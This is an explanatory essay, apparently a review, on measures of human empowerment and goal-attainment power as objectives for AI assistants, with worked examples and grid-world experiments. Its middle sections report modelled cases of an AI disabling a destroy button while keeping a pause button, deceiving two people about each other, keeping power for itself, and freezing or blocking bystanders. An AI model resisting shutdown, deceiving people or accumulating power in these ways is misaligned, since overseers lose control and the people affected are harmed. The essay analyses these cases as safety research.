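- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The terms must therefore grow faster than *C* does.
- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation gives more power. Each term must then be *C* raised to a power greater than 1.
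- Power adds up across parts of life that don't affect each other. This gives the logarithm.

The first condition plays the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's anonymity axiom, and Sen's objection applies to it too. If a broken leg and a holiday are both in the set of goals, the broken leg counts as much as the holiday.

The axioms don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry that it should be 2. A person who can choose reliably among *k* outcomes scores log₂ k bits. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is the negative of the first score when ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham find this natural because the person has complete control in the first case, while chance alone determines the outcome in the second.

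But this gives the AI a reason to remove chance even where people enjoy it. Suppose the goals include a home win and an away win in a football match, both equally likely. A spectator who can't affect the result gets −1 bit from the match. If the AI fixed the match in advance, one result would be certain and the other impossible, and the measure would rise to 0 bits. The AI would gain nothing by fixing the match if ζ were 1, but the axiom about shifting capability rules out that value.

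Heitzig and Potham also prove that their measure, goal-attainment power, is at least as high as empowerment when ζ is 1, each outcome counts as a goal, and a person who never errs makes a single choice. For the faulty lift buttons, goal-attainment power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. With a higher ζ and the other conditions unchanged, goal-attainment power is at least as high as a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action. The guarantee no longer holds when people make mistakes.

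If every action has one certain result and the person never errs, both measures equal log₂ k. Five hundred cans of Coke then still score about 9 bits, provided the designer counts each can as a goal. The improvements come from accounting for error, false beliefs and unreliability, not from judging which goals matter.

### Power over time and soft maximisation

The AI also has to combine power across people, over time and across possible futures. The step across people gives extra weight to those with the least power. For one person, with the remaining settings at 1, the objective is

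L = −log₂ of the expected value of Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−Iₜ)

where Iₜ is the person's power at step *t* and γᵣ is the AI's discount factor. Each term of the sum is a penalty that halves with every extra bit of power. It is 1 at 0 bits, ½ at 1 bit and about 0.001 at 10 bits.

This makes the AI very cautious. In a single step, it might have to choose between giving someone 1 bit for certain and tossing a coin that gives them 20 bits or none. The certain bit has a penalty of ½ and the coin toss has an average penalty slightly above ½, so the AI prefers the certain bit. It would do so even if the prize were a thousand bits. The same caution would protect someone from financial ruin and discourage a founder from staking everything on a new company.

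The axioms don't require this caution. For both time and uncertainty, they allow formulas that ignore, favour or penalise ups and downs. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalty in both cases because they want the AI to avoid periods of low power and to reduce uncertainty.

They also don't have the AI always choose the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

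2^(βᵣ × Q)

where Q is the long-term power it expects after the action, in bits, and βᵣ sets how strongly it favours high scores. With βᵣ at 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to terrible levels. This is a partial answer to Goodhart's law.

Soft maximisation has its own risks. If one action is best and a thousand others are each 1 bit worse, an AI with βᵣ at 5 picks one of the worse ones about 97% of the time, because their combined probability is much higher than that of the best action. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper describes a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world if pressed. A softly maximising robot might press a dangerous switch, so it should stop opening boxes once enough of the switches are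 dangerous. With a lower βᵣ it stops earlier, but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could assume it will make many mistakes when it plans, then use a higher βᵣ when it acts.

### Why the AI would offer a shorter menu

The treatment of mistakes gives a definite answer to how many options an AI should offer. Suppose a person wants one item on a menu of *k* items and is Boltzmann-rational, so that β measures how consistently they choose well. They pick the item they want with probability

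e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Every added item is one more goal they might attain, but it also makes them a little less likely to find the item they want. With *k* equally attainable goals, power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

Another item helps as long as 1/k is greater than ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Setting the two equal gives the best length:

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

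| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, while goal-attainment power is about the same with 20 items as with 2.

The best length depends heavily on β, which designers would have to estimate. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper suggests values from about 3 to 7 for typical error rates from 5% down to 0.1%, which gives a best length anywhere from 19 items to about 1,000. The formula also treats every wrong item as equally tempting and leaves out how the menu is organised. People can find one book among a million in a library because the catalogue is in alphabetical order, so an AI using this model might remove books when it should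 sort them.

### Asking for confirmation

Unlike an empowerment maximiser, Heitzig and Potham's AI has a reason to check an order, because it allows for the possibility that the person gave the wrong one. In their example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and each time they speak they name the wrong one with probability ε. The AI decides in advance to act only after hearing the same answer *k* times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ.

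In each round, the person gives the right answer every time with probability p = (1 − ε)^k and the wrong answer every time with probability ε^k. With the remaining probability, *q*, the answers differ and the round begins again. If each answer takes one step, the person's capability for the goal they have is

C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq)

With an error rate of 10% and γ at 0.99, *C* is 0.891 if the AI acts on the first answer, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The AI therefore asks for one confirmation (*k* = 2), which lowers the chance of a wrong action from 10% to about 1.2% and raises the average wait from one step to about 2.4.

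The 2025 version of this model gave *k* = 3 for the same error rate and discount factor. It didn't count the time spent on the final, successful round, so an extra question carried a smaller penalty. The exact number of questions is therefore less reliable than the general result that an AI of this kind would sometimes ask.

Both versions assume each mistake is an independent slip. Someone who has misunderstood what A does will confirm it as often as the AI asks, and so will someone who clicks "yes" out of habit. The AI in this example also gives weight only to present power. Heitzig and Potham (2025) expect an AI that gives weight to the future to ask more often, because the person keeps the power to decide until the AI acts. Such an AI could then delay an order that the person had thought through carefully.

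### Making commitments

People can also attain more when they know how the AI will respond to them. Suppose a robot can either wash someone's clothes or mow their lawn, and it can offer them two buttons. If it labels the buttons, it must do the labeled task when one is pressed. The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores delay.

| What the robot does | Chance of attaining each goal | Goal-attainment power |
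|---|---|---|
| Washes the clothes without asking | 100% and 0% | 0 bits |
| Offers unlabelled buttons | 50% and 50% | −1 bit |
| Labels the buttons; the person always presses the right one | 100% and 100% | 1 bit |
| Labels the buttons; the person is right 90% of the time | 90% and 90% | 0.70 bits |
| Labels the buttons; the person is right 60% of the time | 60% and 60% | −0.47 bits |

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person and an AI that can commit to any plan. The AI does at least as well, and usually better, by committing at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway, because the person can then take that plan into account. If the AI had only a few buttons for many possible goals, it could group the goals and label each button with the plan that best served one group. It would then be an assistant that follows instructions without guessing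 what the person wants.

The last row of the table shows a serious problem for people who make many mistakes. If someone presses the right button less than about 71% of the time, the robot scores higher by washing the clothes without asking. For a person with dementia who is right 60% of the time and equally likely to want either job, the chance of getting what they want would fall from 60% to 50%, and they would also lose the choice. Asking for confirmation wouldn't restore the choice at a discount factor of 0.99, because the delay would lower the robot's score too much. The preference for reliability causes this problem, since with ζ at 1 the robot would offer the buttons to anyone who did better than chance.

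### Pausing and destroying the AI

A button that turns off the AI gives a person one more option, but using it means losing the AI's help. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. They conclude that the AI will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because a pause interrupts its help temporarily and destruction ends it permanently.

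Suppose a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds one more. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 enables the pause button if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps, but enables the destroy button only if it expects them to press it in fewer than about one in a thousand.

The AI is also less willing to be paused when the person depends on it more. If the person could attain only 50 goals without it, the same formulas lower the limit for the pause button from one step in eleven to about one in a hundred.

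Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI system whose one overriding aim is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The system would protect itself only to keep those people in control, so it should have no reason to disable a destroy button they want to use. But its aim covers their power over the AI, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure covers everything the person might want to do.

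An AI that gives weight to the future would guard people's other decisions in the same way. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper considers a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. If the person can otherwise attain about 100 goals and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that they take it at any step is below one in a million. Few people would object to this for a coma pill, but the calculation leaves out why the person wants it. JenniferRM, who wanted to end her life after 500 good years, would get the same answer from this AI as from an empowerment maximiser.

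### A robot, a key and a locked door

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* contains the only experiment. A robot shared a small grid with a simulated person, and a locked door stood between the person and their goal square. The robot didn't know which square was the goal and treated every open square as a possible one.

In the first phase of training, a program learned by trial and error how a person would walk to each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned which of its actions led to more goal-attainment power, with ζ at 2 and βᵣ rising to 5. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

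This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions in which only the last few bring any benefit. It doesn't show that the new measure is better than the old ones, because the researchers reported no comparison with another assistant. Opening a door also increases the number of squares a person can reach, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistants had already learned to open one by maximising that number. No real person took part, and the task didn't test menus, confirmation, commitments or shutdown.

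Heitzig and Potham derived their results on those four behaviours mathematically, using models with one person and very few choices. They also hypothesise that the AI would, among other things, teach useful skills, share information and follow social norms. For instance, they argue that an AI that expects everyone to drive on the right will do so too, since collisions leave people less able to attain their goals. They report no experiments in the 2026 paper, but announce a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger worlds and testing the approach.

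Some evidence suggests that a related quantity can work on a larger scale. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from a given state, and train agents to reach states that are good starting points for many skills. In the game *Crafter*, this led an agent to build a house. But the agent was increasing its own empowerment, and an assistant trying to increase a person's would also have to predict what that person can do.

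### Incentives to deceive and to gain power

Heitzig and Potham name several incentives that their objective might create and that people might not want, including an incentive to mislead people about each other. In their 2025 example, two people each choose whether to give way or hold out. If only one holds out, that person always attains their goal, and the other does so a third of the time. Each succeeds a sixth of the time if both hold out, and three quarters of the time if both give way.

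If the two people know what to expect from each other, one holds out and the other gives way. But the AI can make each believe that the other will hold out. Both then give way, because each expects to succeed a third of the time by giving way and only a sixth of the time by holding out. In fact, both succeed three quarters of the time. The AI prefers this outcome because the less powerful person does much better, although it has deceived them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the AI predicts.

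The AI might also gain more power than it gives people. Suppose a robot opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the switches people can use and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay the next box. If it has to press the ones it kept to get the next box, it will. An AI doing scientific research could be in the same position if people understood only some of its discoveries.

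Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This defence is weak for deception. Many people want to know the truth even when a false belief would serve their other goals better, and the goals in this example don't include knowing the truth.

Training might also produce what Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking", in which the AI's model of the world is convenient but wrong. On the menu with six items, increasing the estimate of β from 2 to 4 raises measured power from 1.09 to 2.33 bits, though the person chooses no better. They call for independent researchers to check the whole approach for such faults.

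### Who chooses the goals?

The measure also depends on which goals the designer includes. Suppose someone is in one place with a lamp that shows one colour, and the possible goals are four destinations and sixteen colours. At first they have attained one goal of each type, which gives log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit. Access to all four destinations would raise this to log₂ (4 + 1), or 2.3 bits. Control of the lamp would raise it to log₂ (1 + 16), or 4.1 bits, so the AI would give them control of the lamp first.

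Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this difficulty. Some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader, so a poor choice of goals would distort the measure. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead. The designer would then not have to choose a separate list of goals, but the number of lamp colours that count would depend on how the world is described, as it does for empowerment.

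The 2025 paper considers multiplying each term by a weight that reflects how plausible the goal is, which could help. If each colour had a weight of 1/100 and each destination a weight of 1, the person would have about 2.0 bits with access to the destinations and only 0.2 with control of the lamp. The AI would then choose access to the destinations, which is better for most people but wrong for a lighting designer.

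Choosing sensible weights requires knowing what people tend to want. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the set of goals from what language models have already learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data on any particular person. Their AI would then have no information about what an individual wants, but its designers would still depend on a rough account of human values.

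Even with a well-chosen set of goals, getting what one wants adds little to the measure. Suppose the couple from the earlier example could buy their boat in one step. With γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, being able to buy it adds 0.98 to the sum inside the logarithm, and owning it adds 1. Buying the boat therefore raises the sum by 0.02, but lowers it by up to 0.98 for each of the other things they can no longer afford.

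## What happens when one person's power reduces another's?

If the couple who buy a boat take the last mooring in the harbour, a neighbour who wanted it has one fewer option. A measure of the couple's power doesn't include the neighbour's loss. One reader of *Freedom Is All We Need* thought this was a general problem with starting from freedom, because one person's freedom to bring about a future is incompatible with another's freedom to prevent it.

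Glisic replied that the AI would have a reason to look for compromises. Each person might begin with 70% of their values fulfilled, and the AI could raise this to 75% and then 80% as it found new ways to help. This works for moorings, because somebody can build more of them, but not when one neighbour wants to dam a valley that the other wants to keep farming. The valley will either flood or stay dry, and the more control one neighbour has over that, the less the other has.

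### Other people as part of the environment

An assistant that maximises one user's empowerment has no reason to treat other people differently from objects. A person standing in a doorway blocks the user just as a box would, so the assistant gains as much by removing either one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms. The assistant hinders the manager's colleagues without aiming to, because their difficulty in finding a room doesn't affect its score.

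The paper measures a bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment, with the same people. One has learned to help the user. The other, called the reference, acts at random. The loss is

D = J(reference) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The researchers prefer this to counting the places a bystander can reach, which would miss a loss of control.

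The paper's theorem concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment but reduce the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else it does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and it can't predict which assistants will behave this way. But it does show that a narrow corridor doesn't disempower a bystander unless the assistant uses it against them often enough.

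### Four hundred small grids

To find out how often this happens, the researchers generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a 5 × 5 grid. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, which moved to a random square whenever they reached it. The researchers tested four versions of the assistant on 100 layouts each. The weakest could only push boxes next to it, the second could also pull them, and the third had no body and could move any box at any time. The strongest could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

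The researchers trained each version in two ways, once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to get the user to their goal. They call the second method goal inference, although according to the appendix, this assistant could observe the goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises empowerment | Goal inference |
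|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. Under empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

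The paper's definition counts any loss to a bystander, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could still score about 50%. Only the 96% is far above that. The 27% and 31% suggest that bystanders usually did at least as well with an empowerment maximiser as with an assistant that acted at random. The percentages don't measure how much each assistant helped its user.

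### Blocking, neglecting and freezing

In one of the layouts with the largest losses, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened under empowerment but not under goal inference, which gives the assistant a useful place to be by identifying where the user is going. An assistant that only keeps the user's options open may end up standing anywhere.

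In some but not all training runs, an assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on what the trained assistant is compared with. The bystander does worse than with an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident, but no worse than with no assistant. The neglect was worse when the assistant inferred the user's goal, because the user never had a goal in that corner. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had some reason to clear the corner, since doing so gave the user one more place to go.

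The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that under goal inference, the bystander's movements are noise that might keep the user from the goal, and freezing removes it. The empowerment estimate already includes random movement by the bystander, so the assistant has less reason to prevent interference. They didn't test this explanation. The random reference can also freeze the bystander, which makes the reference easier to beat, but this applies to both objectives and so can't explain the gap between 27% and 96%.

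If the explanation is right, the advantage of empowerment depends partly on how the researchers estimated a person's empowerment. They looked three steps ahead and assumed that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. If an assistant always shut a door just as the bystander arrived, the estimate would not reflect this until the door was shut. The bystanders also never changed their behaviour. A real colleague who kept finding the meeting rooms full would complain to the manager, or might give up holding meetings. Because the researchers chose layouts in which the user started out hemmed in, the rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

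### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a preliminary test on 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before their goal counted. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also increased the bystander's reward but reduced the user's.

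The researchers gave both people equal weight but acknowledged that the theory doesn't determine what the weights should be. They suggested that an assistant that accepts a somewhat worse outcome for its user may fit society's values better. The user, who is probably paying for the assistant, might disagree. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

Another problem with adding up people's empowerment is that the total is often higher when one person has sole control than when control is shared. Suppose two flatmates share a heater that can be on or off. If only one of them can set it, that person has 1 bit of empowerment and the other has none. Now suppose both press a button to choose on or off, and a coin toss decides whose choice counts. For each flatmate, if the other presses at random, the heater matches their choice 75% of the time. That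 gives them only 0.19 bits each, or 0.38 in total. An assistant that maximised the sum would therefore give one flatmate sole control, and the total would be the same whichever one it picked.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours those who have least. Their formula for a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and *I* is each person's goal-attainment power. Each person adds a penalty, 2^(−ξI), which shrinks as their power grows. The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula opposes inequality. With ξ at 1, the flatmates' heater gives a P of −1.32 if one of them controls it and −0.83 if they toss a coin, so the AI would choose the coin.

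The form of the penalty follows from axioms, as does that of the individual measure. Under one axiom, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise P, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger. Under an alternative axiom, no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to someone who started with equal power.

Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 is never worth it, however much *k* others who started with 1 bit each would gain. When ξ is 3, the largest such *k* is 7. Eight people with 1 bit each have penalties of ⅛, which add up to 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1. The other seven still add to the total, however powerful they become, so the total penalty is always higher than before.

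The protection is weaker than it sounds. With eight others instead of seven, the AI would accept the loss of one person's last bit if each of the eight ended up with more than 2 bits. It would also accept this loss if 350 others each gained a hundredth of a bit. Protecting that last bit against any gain to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. But then one person with 1 bit would count for as much as a million people with 2 bits each, and the AI would attend almost only to the least powerful.

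Even a low ξ drastically affects the most powerful people. At ξ = 1, the AI would take 10 bits from a billionaire who has 20 to give a hundredth of a bit to a tenant who has 2. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms might seem extreme and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives preventing the concentration of power as a further reason.

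### People who are expensive to help

The choice of formula matters most for people who are hard to help. Glisic's AI would favour people whose wishes are easy to satisfy, so a woman who wants a garden would get one long before her neighbour, who wants to stage an opera, got an orchestra. Heitzig and Potham's AI ignores what either wants, so having modest wishes would be no advantage.

Maximising P takes account of how much money each person needs to gain power. Suppose £1,000 gives one man 1 bit of power, while another, who uses a wheelchair in a city full of steps, needs £4,000 for the same gain. Both start with none, and the AI has £10,000 to divide. To maximise the sum of their power, it would give all the money to the first man. To maximise P with ξ at 1, it would give the first man £3,600 and the second £6,400, which leaves them with 3.6 bits and 1.6 bits. If both men needed the same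 amount per bit, an AI maximising P would split the money equally.

Glisic's rule that others must together gain several times what anyone loses still allows one person to lose a lot if enough others each gain a little. If the multiple is five, the AI may cut one person's score by 0.4 as long as a thousand others each gain 0.002. P has the same weakness.

Heitzig and Potham haven't yet studied how much power people have over one another. They expect their AI to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, because the victim's loss would increase inequality. But an employer can reduce an employee's power without a weapon, and the paper leaves such cases to later work.

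### Who counts?

Both formulas need a list of the people they cover, and the choice of list affects whether the AI has a reason to increase the number of people. Suppose eight people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1. Their penalties add up to 1, and P is 0. If a ninth person is born with 3 bits, P falls to −0.17, even though nobody has lost any power. An AI that counted only living people would therefore have a reason to discourage births, and the death of someone with little power would raise P.

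The designer could remove the reward for letting people die by keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits. But if future people were also listed with 0 bits until they were born, each birth would count as an improvement, and the AI would aim for as many births as possible. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems to arise at large scales, as they do in welfare economics. Glisic notes in *Freedom Is All We Need* that, with his adjustment for population size, an AI might encourage a birth only if it expected the child to score above average.

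Future people also count for less if the AI discounts future outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a penalty a century from now has about 37% of the weight of the same penalty today.

Glisic leaves open how to represent animals and ecosystems, and doubts that human values would give them enough weight. Heitzig and Potham's formula covers only humans. Extending it to animals would greatly change the AI's priorities, because one caged hen with 0 bits would add as large a penalty as 1,024 people with 10 bits each. The same arithmetic applies to newborn babies, who can attain very little by themselves.

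A measure of individual power also places little value on keeping a group together. For example, a choir can perform a piece in four parts, but no single member can. Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could measure every group's power to attain shared goals. But even 20 people form more than a million possible groups, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

### Sen's liberal paradox

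Another response to these conflicts is to give each person a few choices that nobody else can override. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that even this can clash with what everyone wants. In his example, there is one copy of a shocking book, and either a prude reads it, a libertine reads it, or nobody does.

The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the libertine. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, because it might do him good, but would rather read it himself than see it go to waste. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the prude refuses and the libertine reads it, yet both would have preferred the prude to read it.

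Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always give at least two people one protected choice each, respect every unanimous preference and avoid cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In his example, a prude and a lewd man each choose whether to read a book. The lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't, though both would prefer that only the prude read it. An AI that didn't know their preferences would simply protect the two choices and leave both men with the outcome they like less. An AI that knew their preferences could see the better outcome, but could bring it about only by persuading or overruling the prude. Most people would probably accept the worse outcome here, since what the prude reads is his own business. But protecting choices can leave everyone with an outcome they like less, even in private matters, and a measure of power doesn't include that loss.

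### Many assistants at once

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* warns that assistants could contribute to what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over time without any AI intending it. Some groups might also gain power that others lose, for instance if only the rich could afford good assistants.

The paper's own measure, D, could miss this. Suppose a hundred managers have assistants that book meeting rooms, and there are so few rooms that ninety-nine assistants would fill them all. If we replace any one assistant with a random one, the rooms are still full, so D is about zero for each. Yet together the hundred assistants have left everyone else with nowhere to meet. P would include this loss, because it counts everyone's power regardless of who reduced it. But an assistant that maximised P couldn't help by giving up its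 booking, because another assistant would take the room, so someone would have to change the rules for all hundred.

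## Should empowerment replace learning people's values, or limit it?

An assistant that only increased people's power would try to stop a founder from giving her company to its employees, while one that only followed its best guess at her wishes might give the company away because it misread a joke. Designers could combine the two approaches by using a measure of power as a bonus, as a limit, or as a temporary policy while the assistant still knows little about the person.

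### Four roles for a measure of power

A man with 7 bits of power inherits some money. His assistant has estimated how much he would like each of three ways to use it, based on what he says and reads.

| Plan | Estimated value to him | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Invest the money | 2 | 8 bits |
| Rent a cottage for a year | 6 | 7 bits |
| Buy the cottage | 9 | 3 bits |

If the assistant's whole objective is to maximise his power, it invests the money. It doesn't use its estimates of what he values, so mistakes in them can't hurt him. But he never gets a cottage, however much he wants one.

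The assistant could add a **bonus** of *c* points to a plan's value for each bit of power. It then buys the cottage if *c* is ½, rents it if *c* is 1 and invests the money if *c* is 5. The bonus can outweigh small errors in the estimates but not large ones. If the assistant wrongly valued owning the cottage at 20, it would buy it even with *c* at 3. The designer also has to choose *c*, which Du and colleagues did for their lander copilot by counting successful landings.

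**Constraint.** The assistant could choose the plan with the highest estimated value that doesn't reduce his power, which means renting. However wrong its estimates are, they can't lead it to take power away from him. But he can't buy the cottage even if he is certain he wants it.

Heitzig and Potham mention two forms of this constraint: long-term power must never decrease, or it must never fall below its starting level. If the man's investments raised his power to 12 bits, an assistant that could never let it decrease would stop him from spending the gains, while one with a fixed floor would let him go back down to 7. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if arthritis will reduce his power by one bit whatever the assistant does, the assistant can't keep him at 7 bits, and the rule doesn't specify what it should do instead.

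**Holding measure.** The assistant could keep his options open until it knows him better. It might rent the cottage for a year and buy it if he is happy there. This protects him from permanent early mistakes, but someone else may buy the cottage in the meantime. The designer also has to decide when the assistant knows enough to act.

### Assistance games

One theory of how an assistant could learn what someone wants is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it after each of the person's actions:

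P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Because the person and the assistant share the reward, the person has a reason to show what they want, and the assistant has a reason to ask or wait when a mistake would be worse than a delay. Heitzig and Potham object that the theory requires a true reward that the assistant can identify.

When the evidence is good and mistakes do little harm, inferring a person's goal can help them much more than increasing their options. Suppose that one in ten cooking sessions is for bread, and that the cook takes out yeast in 90% of those sessions and 2% of the others. When the cook takes out yeast, the odds are 5 to 1 that they are making bread. If an assistant then turns on the oven, it saves 20 minutes if the cook is making bread and wastes electricity worth 2 minutes otherwise, an average gain of about 16 minutes. An assistant designed to keep every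 recipe possible might clear the worktop instead, which saves 3 minutes whatever the cook is making.

A wrong inference can do much more harm. An elderly man gives away two armchairs and measures his living room. His assistant considers only two explanations: he is moving to a smaller flat (20% likely at first) or he is tidying up (80%). It assumes that people who are moving give away furniture 80% of the time and measure rooms 60% of the time, while people who are tidying do each 10% of the time. The armchairs raise the odds of a move from 1:4 to 2:1, and the measuring raises them to 12:1, or about 92%. The assistant then gives his piano to a charity, but he was making room for his granddaughter's cello so that she could play along with him on the piano.

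The extra evidence made the assistant more confident because the true explanation wasn't among those it considered. An assistant that maximised the man's power would have left the piano alone, since giving it away opens no options for him. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* similarly warns that even a slightly wrong reward can lead to catastrophic outcomes. Even a correct guess protects only the user. In one of the tests with bystanders, assistants that pursued the user's goal harmed bystanders far more often than empowering assistants did.

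### From equal weights to a learned prior

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. Their measure gives every possible goal the same weight, but an assistant could replace these weights with probabilities that change as it learns about the person:

I = log₂ Σ p(g) C(g)^ζ

Here p(g) is the probability that the person has goal *g*, and C(g) is how well they could attain it. If all the probabilities are equal, this measure ranks situations in the same order as the original. If one goal has a probability of 1, only that goal matters.

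The example of the woman choosing between a boatyard and a training course shows what happens in between. With four equally likely goals, the assistant accepts the course. Suppose that people who want to build boats are three times as likely as others to spend a Saturday at a boat show. After she spends one Saturday there, the odds that she wants to build boats rise from 1:3 to 1:1. After a second, they rise to 3:1, and the assistant renews the boatyard lease.

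Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns. For example, designers could raise P(action | goal) to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the assistant never learns anything and simply empowers her, while at ½ it needs four Saturdays to reach odds of 3 to 1. Designers could also have it move its beliefs a tenth of the way back to equal probabilities each month, which would help if she changed her mind. Without new evidence, an assistant that was certain she wanted to build boats would be 92.5% sure after one month and about 86% sure after two.

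The exponent ζ also affects when the assistant acts on a guess. Suppose waiting for instructions would give the assistant a 90% chance of getting her what she wants, whatever that is. With ζ at 2, waiting scores 0.9², or 0.81, so the assistant acts once it is more than 81% sure of her goal. An assistant that maximised her chance of getting what she wants would wait until it was more than 90% sure.

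Even a good guess about what people want may not be enough to justify spending their money. For the couple who want a boat, with γ at 0.99, being able to buy something scores 0.98 and owning it scores 1. If buying the boat rules out everything else, it improves the score only if the assistant is more than 98% sure that the boat is what they want. At 95%, keeping the money would still score higher. If γ were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 81%.

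A learned prior can therefore turn an empowering AI into an ordinary assistant, but the AI may oppose people's purchases until it is almost certain about their goals. The prior also brings back the problem of the piano, because the assistant can only learn about goals on its list.

### Safeguards that don't increase a person's power

Some safeguards limit what an AI does without requiring it to empower anyone. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and two colleagues published in 2020, an AI pursues its task but pays a penalty for changing its own ability to do other things. In simplified form, an action's score is

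R(s, a) − λ × average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ measures how well the AI could pursue side goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing. A robot that knocks over a vase can no longer do anything with it, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to go around the vase.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from gathering power. But Heitzig and Potham point out that AUP measures abilities from the AI's perspective rather than people's. If a tall robot moves someone's reading glasses to a high shelf, its own abilities hardly change, so it receives almost no penalty. If it unlocks a door for someone, it can go through the door too, so it may be penalised for helping.

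Turner calls an AI *non-obstructive* if, for every goal in some set, people with that goal would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it switched off. Large gains for some goals can't make up for a loss to another. If the woman would otherwise have answered the two offers herself, an AI that accepts the course for her is obstructive, because she would do worse if she wanted to build boats.

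Non-obstruction doesn't require the AI to help. An AI that could cure someone's illness but does nothing passes the test, because the person is no worse off than they would be without the AI. Designers also have to predict what people with each goal would do, as with Heitzig and Potham's measure.

### Corrigibility as a singular target

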